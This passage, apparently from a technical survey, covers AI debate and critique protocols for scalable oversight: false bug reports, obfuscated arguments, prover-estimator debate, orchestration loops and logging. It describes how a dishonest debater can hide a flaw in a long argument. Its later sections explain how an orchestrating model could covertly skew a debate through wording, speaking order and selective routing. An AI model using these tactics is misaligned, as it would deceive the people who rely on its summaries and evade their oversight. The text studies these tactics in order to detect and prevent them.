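Raising λ favours longer critiques, which include more of the real bugs but also more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting was best. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. This result supports giving a person the final decision on each reported bug.

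Models have become far better at finding bugs since 2024, but invented faults remain a serious problem. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports confirmed as bugs below 5%. In the study's own reviews, more than 80 agents, including some instructed to refute the claim, unanimously endorsed a supposed security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single test of the software showed that the flaw did not exist.

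The wording of a critic's instructions may contribute to false error reports. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) finds that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. The instructions therefore need to explicitly allow the critic to report no errors.

Missing context also causes many false alarms. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a test of model reviewers on real projects, traces most of them to poor understanding of the surrounding code and ignorance of a project's conventions. A reply from the generator can clear up some of these misunderstandings before they reach a person. Giving the reviewer access to more of the code also helps. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that now reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI and does much better with the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. More than 80% of developers'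 reactions to its comments were positive, though a developer can like a comment that is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Debate and critique both rely on a capable opponent pointing to the flaw in a bad argument. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that opponents often could not do this. A dishonest debater could split a false claim into so many steps that both sides knew there was a flaw somewhere but neither could locate it.

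The method takes no special knowledge. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true even if the main answer is false. It argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with the next claim. After enough repetitions, the claims together support the false answer, and some of them are almost certainly false. The debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't be caught hiding it.

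*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a number x that is the product of two enormous primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of those assertions is false, but identifying it reliably would amount to factoring x. A guess will probably land on a range without a factor, and even if it is correct, the debater can divide that range into ten smaller ones and make the same assertions again.

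The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano collected each had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them hold.

Barnes and Christiano had already found rules against simpler tricks. They required explicit claims and objections so that debaters couldn't dodge questions, and they deducted a small part of the score for choosing which claim to pursue so that debaters wouldn't go in circles. Neither rule solves obfuscation. A later approach requires the debater to write out the entire argument in a form that a human can check, but for a large program that would mean explaining every piece of code in advance.

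### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. A debate goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's estimate favours her answer.
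2. Alice declares Bob's probability for the current claim too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into a few subclaims.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
5. A program works out what these imply for the claim they came from. Alice gains if the implied probability has moved in the direction she declared, and loses if it has moved the other way.
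6. She chooses one subclaim, and the two go back to step 2 with it.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, a human rules on the last subclaim, and the program scores Bob's probability for it against that ruling.

In each round, Alice's average gain is

w × a × (p_new − p_old)

where a is +1 if she declared Bob's estimate too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Bob loses whatever she gains. If he first gives a claim 30% and his estimates for its subclaims then imply 80%, an Alice who declared "too low" gains half of w. The weight w grows every round, so catching Bob late makes up for everything Alice lost earlier.

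Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which fits his view that the whole claim is false. Alice then picks a subclaim, which is probably true, so Bob's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If she splits that subclaim the same way, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation, even if Bob never finds the flaw.

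An honest Alice can win if two assumptions hold. She must be able to answer every subclaim that she introduces, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs every one of 100 steps to hold, ρ is 100. Bob can defeat such an argument by doubting each step slightly, even when all the steps are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol cannot distinguish a true argument of that kind from a false one. Stability is needed only to protect honest provers, since Bob can beat a dishonest one without it.

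The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so a single verdict can still be wrong. Bob needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so she may use only a few. Because his strategy depends on hers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. Their proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to build him, because the construction uses the correct answers. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

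### The protocol of October 2026

Three researchers who found and fixed that error later designed a simpler game with Brown-Cohen, which removes the probabilities (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*).

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and states whether each is true. Her statements must support her answer under a rule that everyone accepted at the start, such as a majority vote.
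2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that the same calculation gives him, and Alice has to split that one.
4. After d rounds, a human rules on the last subclaim. Alice wins if her statement about it was right.

Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the published papers support a statistical method, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she counts must then not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If she claims only 50 of 99 papers, Bob points out that a single mistake could overturn the majority, and she loses.

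A false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeats would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If Alice split every claim into 99 subclaims, a full check would cover 970,299 final subclaims.

This improves on prover-estimator debate. The guarantee now holds for each question, and honesty is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or even suspect any of them. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better with the same kind of argument if it can use human judgement only by asking for rulings. Alice still needs a stable argument and the ability to answer every subclaim.

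The human's rulings also have to be right, which is a demanding requirement. With perfect rulings, an honest Alice never loses, so one loss proves that she was wrong. But if the human independently misjudges 1% of the final subclaims, an honest Alice has about an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 repeats. Lechner and colleagues find a similar weakness in training, where each wrong ruling can lead the models to make several mistakes.

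Neither protocol has been tested with language models, but some of their ideas are easy to borrow. For example, a critic can give a probability for each fault, and whoever sets the rules can disallow long chains of reasoning in which every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims that depend on such chains. For claims about code, a test is often enough.

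### A rule sheet for one code review

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dispute over a proposed code change in which the deciding question is which version of a library is in use. The rule sheet below is for an invented dispute of the same kind. In it, a model has rewritten how an online shop retries card payments, and the shop wants a second model to review the change before it goes live.

| Item | Rule |
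|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer pay twice if the first payment request times out? |
| Format | Critique with replies |
| Sides | The generator defends its code. The critic reports only faults it thinks are real, and may report none. |
| Models | Two models of similar ability from different developers |
| Access | Both can read the whole codebase and the list of installed libraries, and both can run tests on a copy. |
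| Turns | Critic, generator, critic, generator |
| Length | At most five faults, with 100 words for each fault and each reply |
| Form of a fault | File and line, an input that triggers it, the wrong result, and the probability that the fault is real |
| Concessions | The critic can withdraw a fault. The generator can admit one and fix it. |
| Private reasoning | The orchestrator saves it and shows it to neither the other model nor the engineer. |
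| Evidence | A program checks every quotation against its source. A test result outranks an argument. |
| Long arguments | If a conclusion needs more than four steps to hold, its author must supply a test. |
| Decision | An engineer marks each fault real, not real or unresolved. An unresolved fault blocks the change. |

The critic points to the line that resends a request after a timeout and gives a 70% probability that this can charge the customer twice. The generator replies that the payment library ignores repeated requests and quotes the documentation. The program confirms the quotation. The critic then points out that the documentation describes version 5 of the library, but the shop has version 4 installed.

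The generator would need more than four steps to reason through the older version's code, so it has to run a test. The test records two charges. After reading four short messages and one test result, the engineer marks the fault as real.

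## How an orchestrating model runs the exchange

The rule sheet for the payment code sets who argues, for how long and on what evidence. The orchestrating model then runs the exchange as a loop. It sends the critic its instructions, passes each reply to the other side, detects when the argument has stopped producing new points and gives the engineer the result.

```
1  question ← frame(request)
2  for each participant p: briefing[p] ← brief(p, question, rules)
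3  repeat
4      speaker ← choose_speaker(log)
5      view    ← choose_view(log, speaker)
6      reply   ← ask(speaker, briefing[speaker], view)
7      log     ← log + (speaker, view, reply)
8  until stop(log) or turns = limit
9  summarise(log) for a person, or decide(log)
```

The view in line 5 is the part of the exchange that the speaker can read before writing. If everyone writes at once, line 4 picks all of them and line 5 gives them the same view. An ordinary program can handle most of these lines, and a model is needed only for choices that require judgement. In the clause 14 debate, for example, the orchestrator used judgement when it asked the first debater to address clause 3.

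In their July 2026 survey, Motger and colleagues identified 151 designs in 141 studies. Of these designs, 38.4% had a judge, 21.9% had a summariser and 17.2% had a leader, meaning a model that manages turns or speakers. The designs were fairly uniform in their other settings.

| Step | Most common setting | Share of designs | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing (line 2) | No persona beyond the task | 53.6% | Personas written in advance, 28.5%; generated for the task, 17.9% |
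| Speakers (line 4) | All at once | 47.0% | In turn, 42.4%; a mixture, 8.0% |
| Who reads whom (line 5) | Everyone reads everyone | 72.2% | A set network, 23.2%; separate groups, 3.3% |
| Form of messages (line 5) | Word for word | 86.1% | Summaries, 10.6% |
| Memory (line 5) | This debate only | 94.7% | Outside documents, 6.0%; earlier debates, 2.7% |

Motger and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly adopted these settings by convention, since few studies compared them with alternatives. A setting's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is good. The survey's search also ended in July 2025, before most of the systems below appeared.

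### Framing the question and briefing the participants

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator that frames a question in two steps. It first rewrites the user's request as a single instruction that calls for a decision. Then it lists the key elements, the facts and conditions that the decision depends on. If the lawyer typed "Can we get out of this early?", the instruction would become "Decide whether clause 14 permits termination, and cite the clauses that settle it", and the key elements would include the two missed quarters and the January renewal.

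Gaps in that list matter because every participant receives the list and the orchestrator later uses it to judge which arguments are relevant. If the list omits the renewal, an argument that depends on the renewal starts at a disadvantage.

Next, the orchestrator picks a field of expertise for each participant, writes each one a separate prompt and collects their answers before any of them has seen another's. Jin and colleagues justify this with research on human groups, where early opinions anchor later ones and people forget ideas while waiting for their turn. The second reason applies poorly to language models, which don't forget anything while they wait. But prompting the participants separately also lets all the calls run at the same time and preserves the independent first answers needed for a later vote.

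Some direct evidence of anchoring between models comes from *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026), which describes a system that tests, repairs and extends software with little human involvement. For difficult design decisions, the system holds debates between three models from different developers. Reviews of 23 debates found that the first speaker defined the problem and the later ones refined that definition instead of challenging it. Roy has since added a blind opening round, in which each model states its position before reading the others' positions. The evidence is weak because two models wrote the reviews, and one of them, Claude, had also moderated the debates.

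### Choosing who speaks and what they see

Line 4 can be as simple as a list of names. A fixed order is easy to repeat, but it lets the same participant speak first every time. A random order spreads that advantage among the participants. A model that picks speakers can call on whoever still has an objection to answer, though its own opinions can influence the order.

Roy's system uses an information barrier to keep the moderator's opinions from the debaters. Claude is both the moderator and one of the three debaters, so if the two roles shared a context, the Claude debater would read the moderator's notes on how the argument was going. Roy therefore runs the Claude debater as a separate instance that receives only the debate prompt. The moderator sets the order, checks for agreement and writes the summary, but it may not add its own opinions to the debate.

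The barrier works in only one direction, because the moderator still reads everything. The debaters also have different evidence in technical debates, where Gemini can search the project's files while the other two get extracts in their prompts. Both reviews still rated the use of actual code as the debates' best feature, because it tied arguments to specific lines anyone could look up.

A model can also learn to make these choices. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each problem the Conductor writes three lists of equal length. One names the model for each step, another gives that model's instructions, and the last says which earlier replies it may read. In one programming problem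 the plan looked like this:

| Step | Model | Instruction | Earlier replies it may read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 2 | Develop an efficient algorithm | None |
| 2 | Model 0 | Write it in Python | All |

Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems with known answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A plan scored 0 if a program could not read it, 0.5 if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and 1 if it led to the right answer. During training, the Conductor began to combine independent attempts with a final round of debate, although nobody had instructed it to hold debates.

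The Conductor averaged 77.3% over seven tests of mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model in the comparison. On graduate-level science questions, the Conductor scored 87.5%, against 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model on that test. Because a plan can have up to five steps, Nielsen and colleagues checked whether extra calls explained the gain. On four of the tests, they let each of the larger models revise its own answer up to five times, and the Conductor still scored higher.

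In its basic form, however, the Conductor writes the whole plan before any model has replied, so it can't detect partway through that a debater has dodged a question. A later version can call itself, read the result of its first plan and write another. The training also poses a problem for the lawyer, because it rewarded right answers but not exchanges that a person could follow.

Zhou and Chan (2026), in *ORCH*, instead rely mostly on fixed rules to split up the question, assign the parts and merge the answers, which makes the system's behaviour easier to reproduce. An optional component picks models by a running average of their past accuracy, speed and cost. It requires a record of which past answers were right, so Zhou and Chan intend it mainly for testing or for settings where the right answer becomes known later.

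### Turning the transcript into an argument graph

Line 7 usually just adds the reply to a transcript. ARGORA also files it in a graph. Each distinct answer from the experts becomes the root of a tree, and the experts add arguments beneath it, up to three levels deep, each marked as supporting or attacking the argument above it. The orchestrator gives every argument a starting score w between 0 and 1. A program then works up from the bottom of the tree, calculating for each argument

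d = ∏(1 − strength of each attacker) − ∏(1 − strength of each supporter)

strength = w + (1 − w) × d if d is positive, and w + w × d if it is negative

A product with nothing in it counts as 1. (This is ARGORA's default rule in its simplest setting. The system offers others.)

Suppose the claim that clause 14 permits termination starts at 0.5. The argument that the renewal carried all existing terms forward supports it with a strength of 0.6, and the argument from clause 3 attacks it with a strength of 0.8. Then d = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the claim ends at 0.4. Without the clause 3 argument, d = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the claim rises to 0.8. The result therefore depends heavily on clause 3. This is useful to a lawyer who has one afternoon, because she could not learn it from a transcript without rereading the whole argument.

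The arithmetic is exact, but the scores it uses are a model's guesses. If the orchestrator had given the clause 3 argument 0.5 instead of 0.8, the claim would have ended at 0.55 and the verdict might have flipped.

Repetition has a similar effect. If the debater for termination makes the same supporting argument twice in different words, and both copies enter the graph at 0.6, the claim ends at 0.52 instead of 0.4. To prevent this, ARGORA measures how similar each new argument is to those already in the graph and drops near-duplicates.

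Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three GPT-4o-mini experts on seven sets of questions. They compared it with two versions of a majority vote over three answers, one of which used ARGORA's style of instructions. ARGORA beat the better version on five sets, most clearly on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% against 82.4%. But ARGORA used more computation, because its experts also wrote supporting and attacking arguments and its orchestrator scored them. The researchers also set the models' randomness to zero, so the three answers in each vote were probably nearly identical, which makes voting look worse than it is.

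As a safeguard against its own scores, ARGORA has the orchestrator give a second opinion based on the main answers and a shortened transcript, without seeing the scores or the graph. Under certain conditions, this opinion can overturn the result. With the default rule, the safeguard changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The second opinion comes from the same model that set the starting scores, although Jin and colleagues call it structurally independent.

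ARGORA did better on one invented case, in which the researchers planted four kinds of inconsistency in a fake report of a ransomware attack. Its three Qwen3-14B experts found all four. A single Qwen3-14B found none and judged the report real, as did GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only one case, but it illustrates well the kind of work where several readers might catch what one misses.

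### Deciding when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. Many systems also test for agreement, but the result can mean little. Only 2 of Roy's 23 debates formally converged and the other 21 ran to the round limit, yet every one ended with a conclusion marked as agreed.

The system had been counting the disagreements that debaters reported, without checking whether anyone had resolved them. About half the rounds added nothing useful, and no debate ended with advice against building what was proposed. Roy now has the moderator keep a register of open issues, and someone must argue against building before a proposal can go ahead. These changes came after the 23 debates, so the figures don't measure their effect.

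Meta-Moderator, the combined moderator and judge that Hu and colleagues built, learns when to stop. Its training reward has three parts, each worth up to one point. It earns one for replying in the required format, another for stopping when some debater has the right answer or continuing when none has, and a third for giving the right answer. The possible totals are these:

| Does any debater have the right answer? | Meta-Moderator's decision | Reward |
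|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stops and picks it | 3 |
| Yes | Stops and picks a wrong one | 2 |
| Yes | Continues | 1 |
| No | Continues | 2 |
| No | Stops with a wrong answer | 1 |

If some debater was right, the orchestrating model gets a higher reward for stopping and picking a wrong answer than for continuing. It therefore has an incentive to stop as soon as a right answer has probably appeared, even when it can't yet tell which answer is right.

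The results fit that incentive. The test used 500 general-knowledge questions, two Llama-3.1-8B debaters and at most five rounds. With an untrained moderator, the right answer came up in 385 debates, and the moderator failed to choose it in 77 of them. After training, the right answer came up in 351 debates, probably in part because the moderator stopped sooner, and the moderator failed to choose it in 15. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.2%.

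Hu and colleagues then tested the two skills separately. Accuracy was 63.6% when the trained model only chose the answer, after a fixed three rounds, and 62.4% when it only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. Most of the gain therefore came from using both skills together. The trained moderator had no advantage with Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, scoring 69.8% against the untrained one's 70.6%.

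*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) goes further and lets a listener cut off a speaker mid-message. Models are bad at this without training. In a guessing game, Llama-3.1-8B interrupted too early when prompted to decide for itself when to interrupt. Its success rate fell from 74.3% to 50.0%, and the average game grew from 346 tokens to 461. A version trained on simulated conversations learned to wait until an interruption would save tokens without hurting the result. Across three tasks, it used 32.2% fewer tokens.

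One of those tasks was a debate in which the moderator could interrupt. With the trained Llama-3.1-8B as moderator, debates took 782 tokens on average, compared with 1,531 without interruptions. But telling the debaters to be concise brought the average down to 829, so that is worth trying first. Interruption suits debates meant to produce answers better than debates meant for oversight, because a lawyer overseeing the debate who reads only half an argument may never learn what the other half would have contained.

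### Whether another reply is worth its price

None of these rules weighs the cost of another reply against what it might change. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an orchestrator should. In their proposal of May 2026, it keeps a probability for each hypothesis and treats every reply as evidence. After each reply z, it updates its belief in each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

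new belief in h ∝ old belief in h × P(z | h)^α

The exponent α reduces the weight of a source that is unreliable or repeats another. The orchestrator requests another reply only if the reply's expected value outweighs the resources needed to produce it.

Suppose the orchestrator gives an answer a 0.5 probability of being wrong. A critic reports a fault in 80% of wrong answers and in 30% of right ones. If it reports a fault, the probability becomes

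(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

A second critic with the same record, working independently, also reports a fault. The same calculation starting from 0.73 gives 0.88.

If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.73, because a copy repeats the first report whether the answer is right or wrong. Reports from two instances of one model with the same prompt fall somewhere between copies and independent reports. For example, setting α to one half for the second report gives 0.81.

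Whether the orchestrator should ask also depends on the cost of mistakes. If using a wrong answer costs $100 and replacing an answer with one known to be right costs $40, accepting the answer is cheaper on average when the probability that it is wrong is below 0.4.

At 0.5, the orchestrator should replace the answer, at a cost of $40. If it consults the critic first, there is a 55% chance of a fault report, after which it still replaces the answer. There is a 45% chance of no fault report, which lowers the probability of a wrong answer to 0.22, and accepting then has an expected cost of $22.22. The average is

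0.55 × $40 + 0.45 × $22.22 = $32

The critic's report is therefore worth up to $8. The value of the next report depends on what the first one found.

| Reports so far | Probability that the answer is wrong | Best choice now | Value of one more independent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Replace | $8.00 |
| One, no fault | 0.22 | Accept | $1.33 |
| One, fault found | 0.73 | Replace | $0.00 |

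Surprisingly, a second report isn't worth requesting in the last row, because neither possible result would change the decision. If it found a fault, the probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.88, but the orchestrator was already going to replace the answer. If it found no fault, the probability would fall to 0.43, which is still too high to accept the answer.

However, looking only one reply ahead can be too strict. Two more reports would change the decision if both found no fault, and the pair is worth $3.60. Papamarkou and colleagues accept one-step approximations because looking further ahead soon takes a lot of computation.

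In practice, the critic's record is hard to know, because figures like 80% and 30% have to come from past cases where someone eventually learned the truth. A software team can collect them from test results, but the lawyer may have no such cases for this kind of contract. The orchestrator could ask the critic how confident it is, but Papamarkou and colleagues warn that models tend to overstate their chances of success, so its stated confidence also needs checking against outcomes.

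The proposal is an argument with worked designs, and its proponents have not tested it in experiments. They concede that ordinary prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks. Even without good numbers, an orchestrator can check whether any plausible reply would change what happens next, and stop if none would.

### Google's AI co-scientist

In February 2025, Google presented its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes scientific hypotheses. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor model turns the goal into a plan and assigns tasks to specialised agents, some of which propose hypotheses while others review or improve them.

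A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, using a debate of several turns for the leading ones and a quicker comparison for the rest. Each result changes the Elo ratings of the two hypotheses, by the method chess federations use for players. A hypothesis rated 400 points above its rival should win about ten times out of eleven, so it would lose far more points in a defeat than it would gain from a win. Another agent collects the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to later instructions, which are the briefings in line 2 of the loop.

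The ratings record which hypotheses the models prefer, but a false hypothesis can still win every debate. Google therefore also reported laboratory tests, in which some existing drugs that the system had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, inhibited tumour cells. The results are encouraging for the system as a whole, but the contribution of the debates remains unknown because human experts helped select the candidates and the tests did not compare hypotheses chosen with and without debates.

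### What to log

A transcript records what the debaters wrote. To reconstruct a run, a person also needs to know what the orchestrator did between the replies.

| Step | What to save |
|---|---|
| Framing | The user's original request and the orchestrator's version of it |
| Briefing | Every prompt exactly as sent, with the model's name, version and settings |
| Choice of speaker | The order, and the rule or reason behind each choice |
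| Choice of view | The full text each speaker received, and anything the orchestrator cut or summarised |
| Reply | The complete reply, with the time, the cost and the results of any tools |
| Stopping | The result of the stopping test after every round, including the rounds that continued |
| Summary or decision | The text, with a reference from each statement to the reply it came from, and any scores or probabilities behind it |

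The log has to contain the models' replies as well as the settings, because a second run with the same settings may go differently and developers withdraw old models.

An ordinary program should log the run as it proceeds. If someone asks the orchestrator afterwards why it stopped, it will give a plausible explanation that may have little to do with what happened. ARGORA's program reports every starting score, graph, recalculation and overturned result. Papamarkou and colleagues likewise want orchestrators to log their beliefs and decisions. Roy began keeping full transcripts only after the reviews of the 23 debates.

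A standard format would also make runs easier to compare. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design choices behind any debate and suggest recording them in a machine-readable form. When they tried this on ChatEval, an early system in which models debate the quality of a text, they found that its three versions differ in only a few settings, such as whether the debaters take turns or write simultaneously and whether a summariser takes part.

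For the clause 14 debate, a shortened log might read as follows.

| Entry | Action | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame the question | "Can we get out of this early?" and the contract | "Does clause 14 permit termination?" |
| 2 | Ask the debater for termination | Question, contract, briefing | The quarters are consecutive, and the renewal carries all terms forward |
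| 3 | Ask the debater against | The same, with its own briefing, plus entry 2 | Clause 3 restarts the count |
| 4 | Ask the debater for termination to address clause 3 | Its briefing, the contract, entries 2 and 3 | Clause 3 concerns fee discounts, as its heading shows |
| 5 | Ask both for anything further | Their briefings, the contract, entries 2 to 4 | No new clause from either side |
| 6 | Stop | Entries 2 to 5 | Reason: a round without new evidence |
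| 7 | Summarise | Entries 2 to 5 | One page, citing entries 2, 3 and 4 |

If the page the lawyer receives doesn't mention clause 3, she can see from entry 3 that a debater raised it and that the summary left it out.

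## How control of the process can distort the result

A good log makes a missing clause easy to find, but most of an orchestrator's influence is harder to see because it comes from choices that look reasonable one at a time. Suppose the orchestrator in the clause 14 debate leans towards termination, perhaps only because most contracts in its training data allow it. It can word the question so that termination is the default, let that side speak first, put harder questions to the other side and end the debate after a strong reply from the termination side. Every statement in the log would still be true, but the lawyer would be relying on a skewed debate, whether or not the orchestrator intended it.

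### Wording

"Does clause 14 permit termination?" and "Does anything prevent termination under clause 14?" concern the same dispute, but the second question puts the whole burden of proof on the side opposing termination. The concern that a loaded question could distort the result so far rests mostly on argument. The closest experiments varied the instructions around a question, not the question itself.

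In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), two contrarian models ended their debates with closer positions when the moderator was instructed to build consensus than when it was neutral. Measures of the debaters' empathy and confidence did not change, so checking the debaters alone would not have revealed the moderator's influence.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in everyday disputes posted on Reddit. When the instructions gave agreement the same weight as correctness, all the models changed their verdicts more often, but they didn't reach consensus more often. When the instructions made convincing the opponent the priority, the models changed their verdicts less and reached consensus less often.

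An orchestrator also chooses words when it asks follow-up questions. In *WISE* (2025), the orchestrator summarises criticism and then writes specific questions for the models solving the problem. The system did worse when the orchestrator only summarised. Replacing the orchestrator, GPT-4o, with the weaker Phi-4 made little or no difference. The questions therefore influence the result, and even a modest model can write effective ones. It seems likely that an orchestrator could also tilt a debate by questioning one side harder, but *WISE* did not test this.

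The orchestrator can detect loaded wording by running the debate again with the question reversed. If "Does clause 14 permit termination?" and "Is the company bound until the end of the term?" both get a yes, the wording probably decided at least one of the answers. To reduce the risk, both debaters can see the question and object to it before the debate starts, and the lawyer can approve the final version.

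### Speaking order

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the value of speaking first. They formed teams from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, in ten combinations, and gave them 798 multiple-choice questions. The three took turns for four rounds and then voted. Within each combination, they changed only whether the stronger model spoke before or after the other two.

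Xu and colleagues measured influence by counting how often the team chose the stronger model's answer. They included only questions on which the two sides gave different answers on their own and the team settled on one of those answers.

| | Stronger model first | Stronger model last |
|---|---|---|
| Its answer won | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| The team was right | 68.78% | 66.43% |

These disagreements made up about 45% of all questions, so a gap of 21 points on them means that speaking order changed the winner on roughly 9% of all questions. Accuracy moved by only 2.3 points, so many of those changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or even a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy alone therefore misses most of the effect.

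Accuracy can't be measured on moral questions. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used 1,000 disputes, chosen because Reddit's readers had disagreed about them. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 66.1% of the disputes. When they disagreed, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of the debates.

Turn order changed how often GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before answering, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round. When GPT-4.1 went first, only 40% did. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with Claude far more often after reading its verdict than it did independently.

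Sachdeva and van Nuenen also estimated how much one earlier verdict in the same round changes the odds that the next model will repeat it. The odds rose by a factor of 9.2 for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, barely changed for Claude, and halved for DeepSeek-V3.2. An orchestrator with this information could often determine the verdict by choosing the order in which the models speak. In debates among GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude, the models cleared the person who posted the dispute in more than 70% of cases when GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last. GPT-4.1 tends to give that verdict anyway. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

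Each debate ran only once, and the models were older ones that don't reason at length before answering, so the exact figures will not hold for current models. The general result agrees with that of Xu and colleagues, who used different models and asked questions that have right answers.

Going first isn't always the best position. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models read several independently written opinions in one prompt and were influenced more by the later ones. An orchestrator could favor one side by letting it speak first and also placing its reply last in what the others read.

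The orchestrator can check whether speaking order decided a verdict by repeating the debate with the order reversed. It can reduce the effect by collecting every debater's first answer before any of them reads another's, as Roy's system now does. When a stronger model had to speak last, Xu and colleagues instead told it to be less agreeable, which raised its answer's win rate by 9.55 points and accuracy by 1.64 points. But an orchestrator could also use the same instruction to cheat. When the two weaker copies received it instead, they won more often and accuracy fell by 2.42 points.

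### Routing

Routing means deciding who reads what. In some of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed, the leader also filters which contributions go forward to the next stage. If the orchestrator never passes the point about clause 3 to the debater arguing for termination, that debater will not answer it, and its silence will look like a concession. If the orchestrator passes the point on but withholds the debater's answer, the point will look unanswerable.

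The best evidence concerns how much influence a central position gives. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) replaced one model's reply with an openly sexist one and followed its effects through a group of five models. The models predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend and whether patients would return to hospital. In a star-shaped group, the central model answers first, the four outer models read its answer and reply, and the central model then makes the final decision.

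With the small model Qwen3-8B, a biased reply at the centre changed about 27% of the outer models' decisions and about 22% of the central model's own final decisions, even though the central model was writing its own replies again by then. Biased replies from one, two or three outer models had almost no effect, and biased replies from all four changed only about 13.5% of the final decisions. Groups in which every model read every other model's replies were also hard to shift until four of the five replies were biased.

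This experiment does not isolate routing, because the central model also spoke first and made the decision. An orchestrator that forwards only true statements that favour one conclusion would also be subtler than a model that announces that women don't earn much. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the central model has unusual influence, but the claim about selective forwarding still rests on argument. Results also differed between models. Gemma-4-26B often moved away from the planted bias when the models answered one after another, although its decisions still changed.

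Reading the models' explanations would not have reliably revealed the bias. After the biased reply, Qwen3-8B treated the same kind of evidence, such as education or capital gains, as enough to conclude that a man had a high income but not that a woman did. In some cases its explanation rejected reasoning from gender while its decision changed in the biased direction.

An orchestrator that chooses the participants can also sway the result by including many that hold the same view. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, had 50 copies of a small Llama model discuss policy, with opinions on a scale from −2 to 2. When ten copies stuck to strong support for AI safety regulation, the others moved towards them by 1.49 points on average, compared with 0.02 when no copy had a fixed opinion. This is weak evidence because there was no orchestrator, and on the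 other three topics opinions drifted by about 0.7 points in the same direction even without any fixed supporters.

Someone can detect selective routing by checking the log for replies that never reached the side they were about. The best prevention is to have an ordinary program forward every reply in full to every participant, so that the orchestrator doesn't choose what each one sees.

### Weighing

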